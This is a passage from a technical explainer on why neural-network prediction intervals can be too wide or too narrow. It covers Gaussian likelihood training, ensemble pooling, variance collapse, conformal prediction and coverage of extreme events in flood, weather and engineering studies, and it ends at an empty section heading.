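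For example, suppose that the true standard deviation of a river's peak flow is 24, and that two networks miss the true mean by 10 in opposite directions. The best standard deviation for each network is 26. The average of their means is exactly right, so a standard deviation of 24 would be enough for the combined forecast, but averaging their standard deviations gives 26, and pooling gives 27.9. Networks are likely to disagree most where training cases are scarce, so pooling will usually add the most width to forecasts for rare conditions. Some of that width may be necessary, because the networks' own variances are also least reliable for such cases.

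Schulz and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 datasets, with three types of network and seven ways of generating an ensemble. Pooling widened the 90% intervals in almost every case. The width grew until the ensemble had about ten members and then levelled off. Averaging the quantiles left the average width unchanged.

Whether the extra width helped depended on how narrow the individual networks' intervals were. In one example, with 8,192 cases, the Gaussian networks' intervals were somewhat too narrow. Pooling made them too wide, while averaging the quantiles calibrated them. In another, with only 506 house prices, the networks' intervals were far too narrow. Pooling produced calibrated forecasts, while averaging the quantiles corrected only a little of the error. Across all datasets, pooling and quantile averaging gave the Gaussian networks the lower CRPS about equally often. Across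 all network types, pooling did best when the individual networks' coverage was below the nominal level, and its relative performance declined as their coverage rose.

An earlier version of the study, *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (Schulz and Lerch, 2022), included a simulation in which the Gaussian networks were already well calibrated. Averaging the quantiles closed up to 12.5% of the gap in CRPS between the average network and the best possible forecast, while pooling closed at most 2.5%. Both methods benefited from a more accurate mean, but pooling lost most of that benefit by widening the forecast.

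### When the variance collapses

A network with enough capacity can fit every outcome in its training data exactly, noise included. The errors are then zero, and only the term ½ log σ² remains in the loss. This term has no lower limit, and its slope with respect to σ² is 1/(2σ²), so the push towards a smaller variance gets stronger as the variance shrinks.

Suppose that a network fits past river peaks to within 1 cubic metre per second and learns a standard deviation of 1, but new peaks scatter with a standard deviation of 24. Its 90% intervals would contain only about 5% of new peaks, even if the predicted mean were correct. A network that memorises an extreme flood also makes its intervals too narrow, because it predicts a small variance for conditions like those before the flood, where a wide interval may be needed most.

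In *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) investigated how this is affected by regularisation, which adds a penalty for complexity to the loss. They varied how strong the penalties were relative to the Gaussian NLL and how they were divided between the mean and the variance, and found five kinds of result.

| Regularisation | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation |
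|---|---|---|
| Penalties outweigh the data | Flat | Constant |
| Strong penalty on the mean | Flat | Absorbs all the errors as noise |
| Some penalty on the mean, little on the variance | Does not overfit | Matches each training error exactly |
| Weak penalties | Passes through the training outcomes | Close to zero |
| Intermediate penalties | Follows the signal | Follows the noise |

When the penalties are weak, a sharp boundary separates the regularisation settings that produce a flat mean from those that produce a vanishing standard deviation, so a small change in regularisation can take the intervals from far too wide to far too narrow. The same pattern appeared in simulated data, in four benchmark datasets and in a theoretical model that replaces the networks with arbitrary smooth functions.

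In the theoretical model, the local effect of a penalty is inversely proportional to how common the inputs are. If the inputs seen on storm days are a twentieth as common as those on calm days, the penalty's effect is twenty times as strong on storm days. Regularisation that suits calm days can therefore flatten the predicted mean on storm days, and the predicted variance then increases to account for the difference.

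Wong-Toi and colleagues found that they could search along a single line instead of trying every combination of the two settings. Along this line, the weight on the data rises as the mean's share of the penalties falls, and the line passes through the region of good settings. With 20 values per setting, this requires training 20 networks instead of 400, which is still too many for the largest networks. On solar radiation data from a climate model, the method had a mean squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.49 for β-NLL. On some benchmarks its advantage was enormous, but the β-NLL errors there were so large and variable that some runs had evidently failed, so these averages are a poor guide to β-NLL's usual accuracy.

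### Fitting the variance on held-out data

Jordahn and colleagues avoid the collapse by fitting the mean and variance separately. They first train a network to predict only the mean, using squared error, and freeze it. They then fit the variance with the Gaussian NLL on data the network has not seen, where its errors are realistic. Nix and Weigend used a similar step for small networks in 1994. The new method calculates variances from several layers of the frozen network, because the last layer may have lost information needed to predict the variance. It then pools one forecast per layer. These forecasts share the same mean, so pooling adds no disagreement between means.

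The table shows the average NLL on test data, where lower is better. The first three methods learned the mean and variance together, and the researchers then rescaled all variances by one factor fitted on the held-out data. Without this rescaling, these methods performed extremely poorly.

| Outcome | Gaussian NLL | β-NLL | Faithful | Variance fitted on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy of molecules | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
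| Free energy of molecules | −2.84 | −2.90 | −1.48 | −3.16 |
| Polarisability of molecules | −1.36 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Age from photographs | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| California house prices | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Release year of songs | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

For internal energy, the 0.53 difference from the ordinary Gaussian NLL means the new forecasts typically assigned 1.7 times as much probability density to the true value. The method did worse on polarisability, where its mean was also less accurate, and on house prices. Faithful training did badly on the molecules, which fits the concern that layers trained only for the mean discard information about the spread.

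The method also works for networks that would take too much compute to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues applied it to two large chemistry models, each trained on 100 million molecules. Compared with a single constant variance, it lowered the NLL from 0.29 to −1.36 for one model and from −0.35 to −1.94 for the other.

For one molecular property, 200 held-out molecules were enough to outperform the networks that had learned both outputs together. Extreme events would probably require more data, since a random sample of 200 days contains only about ten storm days if storms make up 5% of the record. Held-out data also cannot correct the shape of the forecast. In the hidden-extremes example, a single Gaussian fitted to held-out cases would still give the same overly wide 90% interval.

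### Which error to expect

Intervals for rare conditions tend to be too wide when the network has learned too little about those conditions. This is most likely if the network is small, if regularisation keeps the predicted mean flat or if training stops before the mean has converged. Intervals tend to be too narrow when a large network has memorised a small dataset and learned the variance from the same cases. Pooling the ensemble members makes overly wide intervals even wider, but it can partly correct intervals that are too narrow.

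One network can make both errors. It may fit signal it hasn't learned on storm days as noise, which makes those intervals too wide, and memorise calm days, which makes those intervals too narrow. Its marginal coverage could still be close to the nominal level.

Training the same network with squared error alone helps identify the cause. If this version predicts held-out storm peaks much more accurately, the mean-variance network's variance has included predictable signal as noise. If the mean-variance network's errors are much larger on held-out days than on training days, a variance learned from the training days is probably too small. When neither is true and the intervals are too wide, the more likely causes are pooling and the assumption of a normal distribution.

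## How can intervals reach their coverage target while saying little about extreme events?

Marginal coverage averages over all cases, so a rare group has little effect on it. A network's intervals for storm days can be several times too wide, or so narrow that they miss most of the peaks, while its intervals over the whole year still contain 90% of outcomes.

### Six times too wide for half a percentage point

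In the visible-extremes example, every outcome comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The standard deviation is 1 for 95% of cases and 10 for the other 5%. Unlike in the hidden-extremes example, the network can tell the two groups apart from the inputs, as when a week of heavy rain precedes a flood. It can therefore issue a different forecast for each group. The correct 90% intervals are ±1.645 for ordinary cases and ±16.45 for extreme ones, with a mean half-width of 2.4 across all cases.

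Suppose a network gives correct 90% intervals of ±1.645 for ordinary cases, which make up 95% of the data, but gives extreme cases an interval of ±100. That interval contains practically all extreme outcomes instead of 90% of them. Marginal coverage is then 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 100%, or 90.5%, while the mean half-width rises to 6.6. The extra half point of coverage would be hard to detect in a test with 1,000 cases, where measured coverage has a standard error of about one percentage point. The difference would reach two standard errors only with roughly 14,000 cases. Narrowing the ordinary intervals to ±1.62 would bring coverage back to 90%.

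Making intervals too wide for extreme cases can raise marginal coverage by at most half a point, because correct intervals already contain 90% of those outcomes. Intervals that missed every extreme outcome would lower it by 4.5 points. Measuring coverage on the extreme cases alone would help, but an interval of ±33 already contains 99.9% of them, so its coverage would be almost the same as that of an interval of ±100.

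### The narrowest intervals can miss most extremes

Reporting the mean width shows that the ±100 intervals are too wide, but choosing the forecast with the lowest mean width leads to intervals that are too narrow for extreme events. A constant interval of ±1.88 also has 90% marginal coverage and is 21% narrower on average than the correct pair, so it would win a comparison based on marginal coverage and mean width. Yet it covers 94% of ordinary outcomes and only 15% of extreme ones.

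The narrowest intervals with 90% marginal coverage are even worse for extreme cases, where they have zero width. They are ±1.94 for ordinary cases, so the mean half-width is 1.84. Widening an interval slightly adds coverage in proportion to the density of outcomes at its ends. Extreme outcomes are so spread out that, for the same increase in mean width, widening their intervals always adds less coverage than widening the ordinary ones.

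*Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) illustrates the general rule with two equally common groups, one noisier than the other. The shortest intervals with 90% marginal coverage have the same probability density at their ends in both groups, so the noisier group gets less than 90% coverage and the quieter group gets more. Maximising sharpness subject to calibration is safe for storm days only if the intervals must also be calibrated on those days.

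Constant-width intervals are common in practice. Basic split conformal prediction uses roughly the 90th percentile of a trained model's absolute errors on held-out data as the half-width for every new case. This guarantees 90% marginal coverage if the new cases resemble the held-out ones. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) notes that, for a given weather variable, such an interval has the same width however severe the event.

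In *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, Boruah (2026) tested prediction intervals for how much repeated stress steel withstands. The model was an ensemble of decision trees rather than a neural network, trained on part of a dataset of 437 steel samples. Over 50 random splits of the data, constant-width 90% intervals covered 91.8% of outcomes overall but only 75.8% in the quarter of the range with the highest predicted strength. Intervals that varied with the expected size of the error covered between 87.2% and 94.0% in every quarter without being wider on average, so the low coverage at high strength came mostly from using the same width for every sample.

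Weather forecasts show a similar gap. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI weather models on temperature and precipitation. For all three, coverage was lower when the outcome exceeded the 95th percentile for the place and date than it was overall. A conformal correction brought overall coverage almost exactly to 90%, but coverage of the extremes still fell short, especially for precipitation. This evidence is harder to interpret because part of the shortfall is unavoidable: even a perfect forecast covers fewer of the outcomes that turn out to be unusually high. Boruah's comparison avoids this problem because it groups samples by their predicted strength.

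### Calibrated forecasts that ignore the inputs

A forecaster who ignored the inputs and always used the long-run distribution of outcomes would also issue the constant interval of ±1.88. This forecaster is calibrated at every nominal level, because the outcomes of all cases together follow that distribution. For instance, its 99% interval contains 99% of all outcomes but only 80% of the extreme ones.

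A forecast that is the same every day can reach its coverage target, but it can't help a city on a river decide whether to put up its flood barriers. The climatological forecaster described by Gneiting and colleagues is an example. It fails a stricter kind of calibration that they defined, but checking this requires knowing the true distribution for every case.

A forecast can also vary from case to case without carrying any information about the spread of outcomes. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) constructed an example in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* where such a forecast still has a perfect calibration curve, which plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities.

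In the counterexample, outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each case, the forecaster draws an unrelated number z from the same distribution, then forecasts a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with scale |z|. The outcome divided by |z| follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 1, because it is, up to sign, the ratio of two independent normal variables. Outcomes therefore fall below each forecast quantile exactly as often as they should, and the calibration curve is perfect.

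The resulting 90% interval is ±6.31|z|, which averages ±5.04, about three times the correct ±1.645. One interval in ten is narrower than ±0.8, and one in ten is wider than ±10.4. Marginal coverage is exactly 90%, but the user cannot tell that these differences in width are meaningless.

Levi and colleagues then tested the idea on simulated data in which the true standard deviation varied between 0.1 and 1. They drew the predicted standard deviations at random between 1 and 10, then adjusted the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies in 6,000 further cases. This made the calibration curve almost perfect, although the predicted standard deviations were still unrelated to the true ones. The same happened with a road-scene object detector whose uncertainty outputs had not been trained.

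The counterexample shows that the calibration curve is not enough as the only test, but it doesn't discredit the adjustment. When the detector had learned its uncertainties, the adjustment improved them about as much as Levi and colleagues' own method did. They also proposed comparing predicted and actual errors among cases with similar predicted standard deviations. This comparison detects random widths but not constant ones, so they also report how much the predicted standard deviations vary.

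### When good averages hide poor intervals

List, Park and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *On the Energy Distribution of the Galactic Center Excess' Sources*, a study of unexplained gamma rays from the centre of the Milky Way. They trained neural networks on simulated telescope maps, for which they knew the right answers. One network used a Gaussian likelihood to estimate how much of the radiation came from each kind of source. Its error bands were well calibrated overall on 500 new simulated maps.

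But the bands for the Galactic disk and the diffuse background could be somewhat miscalibrated among narrower sets of simulations, including those that best matched the real telescope data. The training simulations covered a broad range of possible skies, and errors in different parts of that range can cancel out when averaged. For the real sky, calibration near the best match matters more than average calibration. List and colleagues suggest concentrating additional training data near that match.

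They also warn that well-calibrated error bands need not be useful, and give the example of another forecaster who issues bands of random width. They therefore report widths alongside calibration. This is better than reporting calibration alone, but both measures can still look good when most extremes are uncovered, as with the constant ±1.88 interval.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, argue that good average coverage guarantees nothing about the interval for any individual case. To show this, they simulated many datasets with the same inputs, trained networks on each, and calculated how often the interval for each input would contain a new outcome. They then averaged the squared gap between this coverage and the nominal level over all inputs. This average equals the squared error of the average coverage,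 which is the only part an ordinary coverage check detects, plus the variance of coverage between inputs.

In one simulation, the noise varied with the input, but both methods tested assumed it was constant. On average, the first method's 90% intervals covered 86% of outcomes and the second's covered 83%, so the first would look better in an ordinary test. For individual inputs, however, the first method's coverage typically missed the target by about 10 percentage points, compared with 7 for the second.

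They repeated the exercise with data modelled on Boston house prices. Average coverage was usually close to the 80% target, but the intervals for almost every house were too wide or too narrow. Coverage for an individual house typically missed the target by 17 or 18 percentage points. These networks did not predict a separate noise variance for each input, so a mean-variance network might do better. The argument still applies to it, because average coverage can hide these errors whichever method produces the intervals.

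### What a guarantee for every case would cost

Without strong assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the obvious remedy, which is the right coverage for every possible input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that this is because the outcomes for one exact input could differ completely from those for its neighbours. Earlier researchers had proved that, when inputs vary continuously, guarding against this possibility requires intervals of infinite expected width for almost every input.

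Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, which requires the target coverage only within groups that make up at least a given share of cases. A simple way to achieve this is to raise the marginal level. To guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases, the intervals must contain at least 99.5% of all outcomes, because the 0.5% they miss might all fall in one group. They proved that no method can do much better without assumptions about the data.

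In the visible-extremes example, a constant interval with 99.5% marginal coverage is ±16.45. This is the right width for the extreme cases but ten times too wide for the ordinary ones, so protecting unknown groups this way makes nearly all intervals too wide. Forecasters can avoid most of the extra width by naming the groups in advance, such as days after heavy rain, and checking or correcting the intervals for each group.

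Intervals can also be uninformative when the nominal level is high. With fewer than 999 held-out cases, split conformal prediction returns an infinite 99.9% interval. Pasche and colleagues found that at high levels, classical conformal intervals for river flow either were uninformative or covered too few outcomes.

### Telling honest width from excess

A wide interval is justified if outcomes vary that much among cases with the same inputs. Real data rarely contain many cases with identical inputs, so researchers can instead examine a group of similar cases, chosen without looking at their outcomes. Boruah set the group boundaries using only the training data, so that the test predictions could not influence them.

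Within such a group, the size of the errors is much more informative than coverage. Suppose a test set contains 20 extreme cases from the visible-extremes example. An interval of ±100 would contain all 20 outcomes, but the correct interval would also do so 12% of the time, so full coverage is only weak evidence that the interval is too wide. The typical error would be about 10, give or take 1.6, while a Gaussian interval of ±100 implies a standard deviation of 61, so even 20 cases are enough to show that the interval is far too wide.

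Comparing the network's errors with the spread of the outcomes around their own average also helps show why an interval is wide. If storm peaks vary by 50 cubic metres per second around their average but the network's errors are typically 150, most of the width comes from a wrong predicted mean. The comparison requires a reasonably uniform group of events. If the group mixes light and heavy rain, the outcomes will vary more than they would on days with the same rainfall, and an overly wide interval may look justified.

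*Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, calls a forecast sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast, such as one based on the long-run distribution. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) likewise holds that, for a given level of calibration, a forecaster gives early warning if the forecasts are sharper than the long-run distribution. But the correct intervals in the visible-extremes example are wider on average than those from the long-run distribution, with a mean half-width of 2.4 compared with 1.88. They still give warning, because they widen when an extreme outcome is possible.

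Comparing variances is safer. The long-run variance equals the average variance among cases with the same inputs plus the variance of the mean across different inputs. Correct predicted variances can therefore exceed the long-run variance on some days, but not on average. In the visible-extremes example, the long-run variance and the average of the correct variances are both 5.95, while the ±100 intervals give an average predicted variance of 186. This check cannot detect a distribution with the wrong shape, so the forecast in the hidden-extremes example would pass it.

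Physically impossible values in a forecast can also reveal a problem. The river forecast with a mean of 220 and a standard deviation of 240 assigns 18% of its probability to negative flows. Clipping the interval at zero removes the negative values, but *Nonnegativity Shapes Predictive Uncertainty* points out that clipping does not change the distribution above zero, so the upper end remains at 615.

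An interval with a negative lower end can still have an upper end that is too low. Suppose that the flow follows an exponential distribution, which is never negative and has a long upper tail. If its mean is 220, its standard deviation is also 220, and a Gaussian 90% interval runs from −142 to 582. The correct interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, runs from 11 to 659, so the upper end of the Gaussian interval is 77 too low.

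Limits on a variable's values, such as zero for precipitation, can also push coverage above its target even when the intervals aren't too wide. Asch and colleagues found that one model's precipitation intervals covered too many outcomes over Antarctica, where both ends of the interval and the outcome were often exactly zero.

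## How wide have the intervals been in published experiments?

In some published experiments, neural networks that predict a normal distribution gave 90% prediction intervals that were wider on average than the full range of the outcomes. The normal distribution explains only part of that width, and poor training probably explains most of the rest. Studies of waves, floods and weather also found forecasts whose ranges were too narrow for the largest outcomes.

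### Wider than the range of the outcomes

The most direct comparison comes from Pourkamali-Anaraki, who used four methods to produce 90% intervals:

- **Gaussian network:** a mean-variance network trained with the Gaussian NLL.
- **t-network:** outputs the centre, scale and tail heaviness of a Student t distribution, so a few extreme outcomes need not inflate the scale.
- **Quantile networks:** one network predicts the 5th percentile and another the 95th.
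- **Dropout network:** predicts a single value, but randomly switches off about 20% of its units each time. The interval spans the middle 90% of 100 such predictions.

In each comparison, the networks had the same hidden layers and little tuning.

The first test used artificial data in which outcomes followed a straight line, with normal noise that grew with the input. To create outliers, 10% of the points received extra noise with three times the usual standard deviation. On 100 new points, the Gaussian intervals averaged 6.36 in width and the t-network's averaged 5.20. Both covered 95% of outcomes, above the 90% target. The quantile networks also met the target, with narrower intervals than either, while the dropout network covered only 78%.

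The noise is known, so these widths can be compared with the correct ones. If the inputs are spread evenly over their range, correct 90% intervals have a mean width of 4.87. A Gaussian network that had learned the mean and variance perfectly would average 5.67. The assumption of a normal distribution therefore accounts for about half of the Gaussian network's excess width. This share is rough, because the mean width depends on the 100 randomly drawn inputs and could easily be 6% higher or lower.

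The differences were much larger on two standard datasets, one on the strength of 1,030 concrete samples and the other on the energy needs of 768 buildings. Pourkamali-Anaraki trained each network 20 times and calculated the mean interval width each time. The table shows the median of these 20 means.

| Data | Range of outcomes | Hidden units | Gaussian width | t-network width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
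| Concrete strength | 80.3 | 8 | 170.8 | 34.7 |
| | | 16 | 146.8 | 21.7 |
| | | 32 | 130.4 | 18.9 |
| Energy needs | 37.1 | 8 | 49.5 | 8.2 |
| | | 16 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| | | 32 | 15.6 | 5.9 |

A single interval from the weakest concrete sample to the strongest would be 80.3 wide and contain every outcome, so the Gaussian intervals were less informative than this fixed interval, which requires no forecast. In one run, some Gaussian intervals reached almost 1,000, and some had negative lower ends, although strength cannot be negative.

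The narrower intervals sometimes fell short of 90% coverage. No method reliably reached that level on the concrete data, where the dropout network's median coverage was only between 40% and 60%. On the energy data, the Gaussian network always exceeded 90%, while the t-network's median coverage was 88.3% with 16 or 32 units. The t-network's intervals were therefore narrower partly because they covered too little, but a shortfall of about two percentage points can't explain why, with 16 units, they were about a fifth as wide as the Gaussian network's.

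### A few enormous intervals

The last dataset contains 10,000 students' scores on a scale from 10 to 100. Pourkamali-Anaraki split the students into five groups, then trained a network on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been tested once. The table shows averages over the five tests.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Gaussian coverage | Gaussian width | t-network coverage | t-network width |
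|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 90.4% | 198.4 | 90.0% | 6.76 |
| 1 | 16 | 91.9% | 199.0 | 89.8% | 6.75 |
| 1 | 32 | 93.9% | 185.3 | 89.8% | 6.72 |
| 2 | 8 | 92.8% | 134.7 | 89.8% | 6.73 |
| 2 | 16 | 97.0% | 165.9 | 91.9% | 6.78 |
| 2 | 32 | 96.1% | 94.8 | 89.6% | 6.70 |
| 3 | 8 | 97.7% | 119.8 | 95.7% | 10.97 |
| 3 | 16 | 93.8% | 59.3 | 91.7% | 7.44 |
| 3 | 32 | 89.6% | 8.98 | 92.7% | 7.02 |

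The interval widths must have been very uneven, because their mean was 199 but coverage was 92%. An interval 199 wide, centred on any possible score, would contain every other possible score, so coverage would have been close to 100% if all the intervals had been about that wide.

For example, suppose that 81% of the intervals were 6.7 wide and covered 90% of their outcomes, while the other 19% covered all of theirs. The wide intervals would have to average about 1,000 to bring the mean up to 199. The median width would still be 6.7, and most students would have received a useful forecast. The figures would also fit a single failed network among the five, with intervals averaging about 970. Median widths for each of the five tests would distinguish these cases, but the published table gives only means. The medians for concrete and energy don't help either, because each is a median of 20 mean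 widths.

The widths are also too large for the normal distribution to be the only cause. A forecast of 55 for every student could never be wrong by more than 45 points, and a Gaussian 90% interval with a standard deviation of 45 is 148 points wide. Four of the nine Gaussian networks had a mean width above 148, so some of their predicted standard deviations must have been far above the errors of even this crude forecast. Either the predicted means were far off for some students, or the predicted variances did not match the errors.

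The network with three layers of 32 units also assumed a normal distribution, yet its mean width was only 8.98, with 89.6% coverage. The smaller networks' extra width of up to 190 points must therefore have come from how poorly they learned, perhaps through the feedback loop in which a large predicted variance slows the learning of the mean. Pourkamali-Anaraki also concludes that a larger network can reduce the overestimated variance, but that Gaussian networks are too sensitive to their design.

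The t-network still has a practical advantage, because it gave reasonable widths at every size without much tuning. It is unclear how much of this advantage would remain if the Gaussian networks were trained more carefully. The experiments also do not show how either network handles rare events, because only the artificial data contained deliberate outliers and the coverage figures do not separate extreme outcomes from ordinary ones.

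### Temperature and rain

The shape of the distribution should matter more for rain than for temperature, because rainfall can't be negative and is often close to zero, with occasional very large amounts, whereas temperatures are closer to normally distributed. In *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, Brettin and Zanna (2026) compared mean-variance networks with a network that predicts 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

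For temperature, each of 1,501 weather stations had its own networks, trained to estimate the day's maximum from air pressure and related measurements. The quantile network had the lower CRPS at 836 stations, or 56%, but the difference was statistically significant at only 19. The significance test was not very sensitive, because it mostly compared the two networks' average scores on different random samples of days. Some days are harder for both networks, and this variation can hide a real difference between them.

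The networks differed more clearly in calibration. The quantile network was better calibrated at 278 of 350 stations in North and South America. Its forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from perfectly calibrated ones at 55 stations, compared with 11 for the mean-variance network. CRPS improved most in the southeastern United States and Alaska. In examples from Tampa and Sacramento, the quantile forecasts allowed for unusually cold winter days without becoming much wider on the warm side, which a symmetric normal distribution cannot do.

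For rain, Brettin and Zanna used satellite measurements and tested on about 22,000 cases. The quantile network was clearly the best. The mean-variance network had the worst CRPS, worse even than a network that predicted a single value with no uncertainty.

That result is surprisingly bad, because a forecast distribution normally scores better than a single predicted value, for which the CRPS equals the absolute error. In the hidden-extremes example, the Gaussian 90% interval is 2.1 times as wide as necessary, but the Gaussian forecast still has an average CRPS of 1.03, compared with 1.16 for always predicting the mean. If the errors were normal and both networks predicted the same mean, the Gaussian forecast would score worse only if its standard deviations were at least 2.8 times too large.

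Excess width is thus a likely explanation for the rain result, but a less accurate mean could also have contributed. Brettin and Zanna tried to keep the mean accurate by training it first, with the variance held fixed. They do not report interval widths or coverage, so it is unclear how much of the poor score came from width.

### Ship loads and turbulent waves

In *Quality measures for the evaluation of machine learning architectures*, Guth, Mojahed and Sapsis (2024) studied two simulated systems with extreme outcomes. In one, a ship sails through very rough seas, and neural networks predict how strongly the waves bend its hull. The other is a simplified model of deep-water waves, in which energy occasionally concentrates into an exceptionally high peak.

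The researchers compared ensembles of eight networks, dropout networks, Bayesian networks (which draw their weights at random from learned distributions) and Gaussian processes (a statistical method that predicts from similar training cases). They judged the uncertainty estimates by the normalised residuals (errors divided by predicted standard deviations), whose variance should be 1. A smaller variance means the predicted standard deviations are too large.

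Some of their networks had a Gaussian output layer, but it learned a single noise variance for all inputs, so these are not mean-variance networks. Their forecasts can be wider for some cases than for others only because the predictions vary more across ensemble members or repeated dropout runs in those cases.

On the ship data, the Gaussian process, the ensemble with a Gaussian layer and the dropout network with a Gaussian layer were well calibrated. The Bayesian network and an ensemble without a Gaussian layer gave intervals that were too narrow. For the ensemble, this is probably because its intervals reflected only the disagreement between networks, while the loads also varied with random wave conditions that the inputs did not describe.

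The dropout rate strongly affected the predicted uncertainty. With 25% of the units switched off during training and prediction, the standard deviations were too small for many new cases. At 50% they roughly matched the errors, and at 75% they were much too large. The data were the same each time, so the excess came from the method. Pourkamali-Anaraki kept the rate at 20% and found that coverage still depended heavily on the data. On the student scores, the dropout intervals covered 97% to 99.7% of outcomes, with mean widths of 17 to 36, several times those of most t-networks.

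In most tests, Guth and colleagues described the waves approaching the ship with ten numbers. When they gave the network the full wave record instead, its predicted standard deviations became much smaller. Judging by the normalised residuals, they were still slightly too large, if anything, so the forecasts had not become overconfident.

The wave model has no random noise, so Guth and colleagues left the Gaussian layer out of that part of the study. They advise against using it on noise-free data because training has trouble converging, probably because the predicted variance collapses towards zero.

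In the hardest version of the wave task, with 20 inputs, the dropout network had the smallest uncertainties but underestimated its largest errors. The Gaussian process had much larger uncertainties, which matched its errors. Its intervals were wide because its predictions were poor, and narrowing them without improving the predictions would have made them overconfident.

These results provide little evidence about learning from rare events. The ship study sampled the wave inputs evenly, out to 4.5 standard deviations from their mean, so extreme waves were far more common in the training data than at sea. The comparison also shows the distribution of normalised residuals only over all test cases, not separately for the most extreme ones.

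### Flood forecasts that are too wide and too low

In *The need for uncertainty*, Baste, Lerch and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast river flow without assuming a normal distribution. They used daily weather and flow data from 196 Swiss catchments and tested the networks on 20 later years. One network predicted a mixture of three asymmetric Laplace distributions, so its forecasts could be lopsided and have several peaks. Another predicted a logistic distribution, and a third predicted quantiles directly.

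The mixture had the largest average standard deviation, at 0.77 millimetres of runoff per day, compared with 0.66 for the logistic forecast. But its range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was the narrowest, at 1.51 millimetres compared with 1.59. Its long tails raised the standard deviation without widening the middle of the forecast. The standard deviation can therefore rank forecasts differently from the interval width, which is a further reason to report the width itself.

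Despite these long tails, the forecasts were often too low for high flows. Outcomes fell between the 95th and 99th percentiles 2.4 times as often as they should have for the mixture forecasts and 2.1 times as often for the logistic ones. For the highest 0.1% of flows, the peak exceeded the logistic forecast's 99th percentile about a third of the time. The last figure exaggerates the problem because it covers only days chosen for their extreme outcomes.

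At the low end, the forecasts included impossible negative flows. The lowest 1st percentile in the test period was −95 millimetres per day for the mixture and −20 for the logistic forecast, but only −0.6 for the network that predicted quantiles directly. The mixture forecast had both problems during a flood on the river Allondon in January 2004, when flow peaked at about 51 millimetres per day. Its 1st percentile was −19, yet its 99th percentile was still below the peak. Widening this forecast equally in both directions to cover the peak would have added more impossible values.

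When flood warnings are based on the upper limit, raising it also increases false alarms. Baste and colleagues classified 1,303 floods by severity. Warnings based on the 99th percentile of the logistic forecast gave the right class for 704 of them and produced 261 false alarms. An ordinary network that predicted a single value got 337 right, with 25 false alarms. They also trained a separate network to choose which percentile to use. It usually chose the 95th, and got 605 right with 132 false alarms. A city where missed floods do severe damage might still prefer the 99th percentile.

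### Do the intervals widen for the right events?

*Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels* tests a way to add prediction intervals to four existing AI weather models without retraining them. The intervals should be wider when large errors are more likely, so the method compares a model's internal representation of the current weather with those of earlier cases and assigns a larger standard deviation when the current weather is unfamiliar. It then multiplies the standard deviations by a factor chosen to give 90% coverage. The tests used 100 dates in 2021, each three days before the start of a weather disaster.

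The intervals widened for some extreme events. The standard deviation of sea-level air pressure exceeded 1,000 pascals for tropical cyclones such as Typhoon Rai and stayed below 500 for routine mid-latitude weather. But the widths were only loosely related to the errors. For AIFS, the European weather centre's model, the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was between 0.25 and 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was weaker for the other three models.

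The new intervals were narrower than those from split conformal prediction, which uses one width for all cases, in 81% of usable comparisons. This figure somewhat overstates the advantage, because each comparison in the neural tangent kernel study used the better of two versions of the new method. For AIFS temperature forecasts one day ahead, the mean standard deviation was 1.98 degrees, compared with 2.86 for the conformal method, and coverage was about 90% for both. The conformal method's coverage was measured on only 20 test cases, so it is imprecise. For another model's temperature forecasts, conformal coverage was 100%, so those intervals were wider partly because they covered more outcomes than necessary.

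The intervals had much more serious problems for two of the weather models, Pangu-Weather and Aurora. For Pangu-Weather, one version of the method covered 91.1% of outcomes, but its mean standard deviation was 35,529, averaged over variables with different units. The other version reduced this to 1,706 but covered only 68.4% of outcomes. The study attributes the enormous values to numerical instability. For Aurora, the version that had worked for Pangu-Weather gave intervals that were far too narrow, with 58.1% coverage. Neither result involved training with a Gaussian likelihood, so other causes can also produce good coverage with uselessly wide intervals.

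Even the wider typhoon intervals may have been too narrow. Twelve hours into one AIFS forecast of Typhoon Rai, the largest pressure error near the storm's centre was more than 5,200 pascals. A 90% interval would contain that error only if the standard deviation were at least 3,160 pascals. One large error does not prove that the intervals were too narrow, but overall coverage near 90% does not rule it out, as Boruah's tests on steel showed. The study does not report coverage separately for typhoons.

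## Which measurements reveal intervals that are wider than they need to be?

Excess width shows up differently in each of the standard tools forecasters use to judge prediction intervals. The two worked examples have known answers, so we can use them to test these tools. In the hidden-extremes example, a perfectly trained Gaussian network gives every case a 90% interval of ±4.01, although ±1.88 would be enough. In the visible-extremes example, a network gives ordinary cases the correct interval of ±1.645 but gives the extreme 5% an interval of ±100 instead of ±16.45.

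### Coverage and mean width

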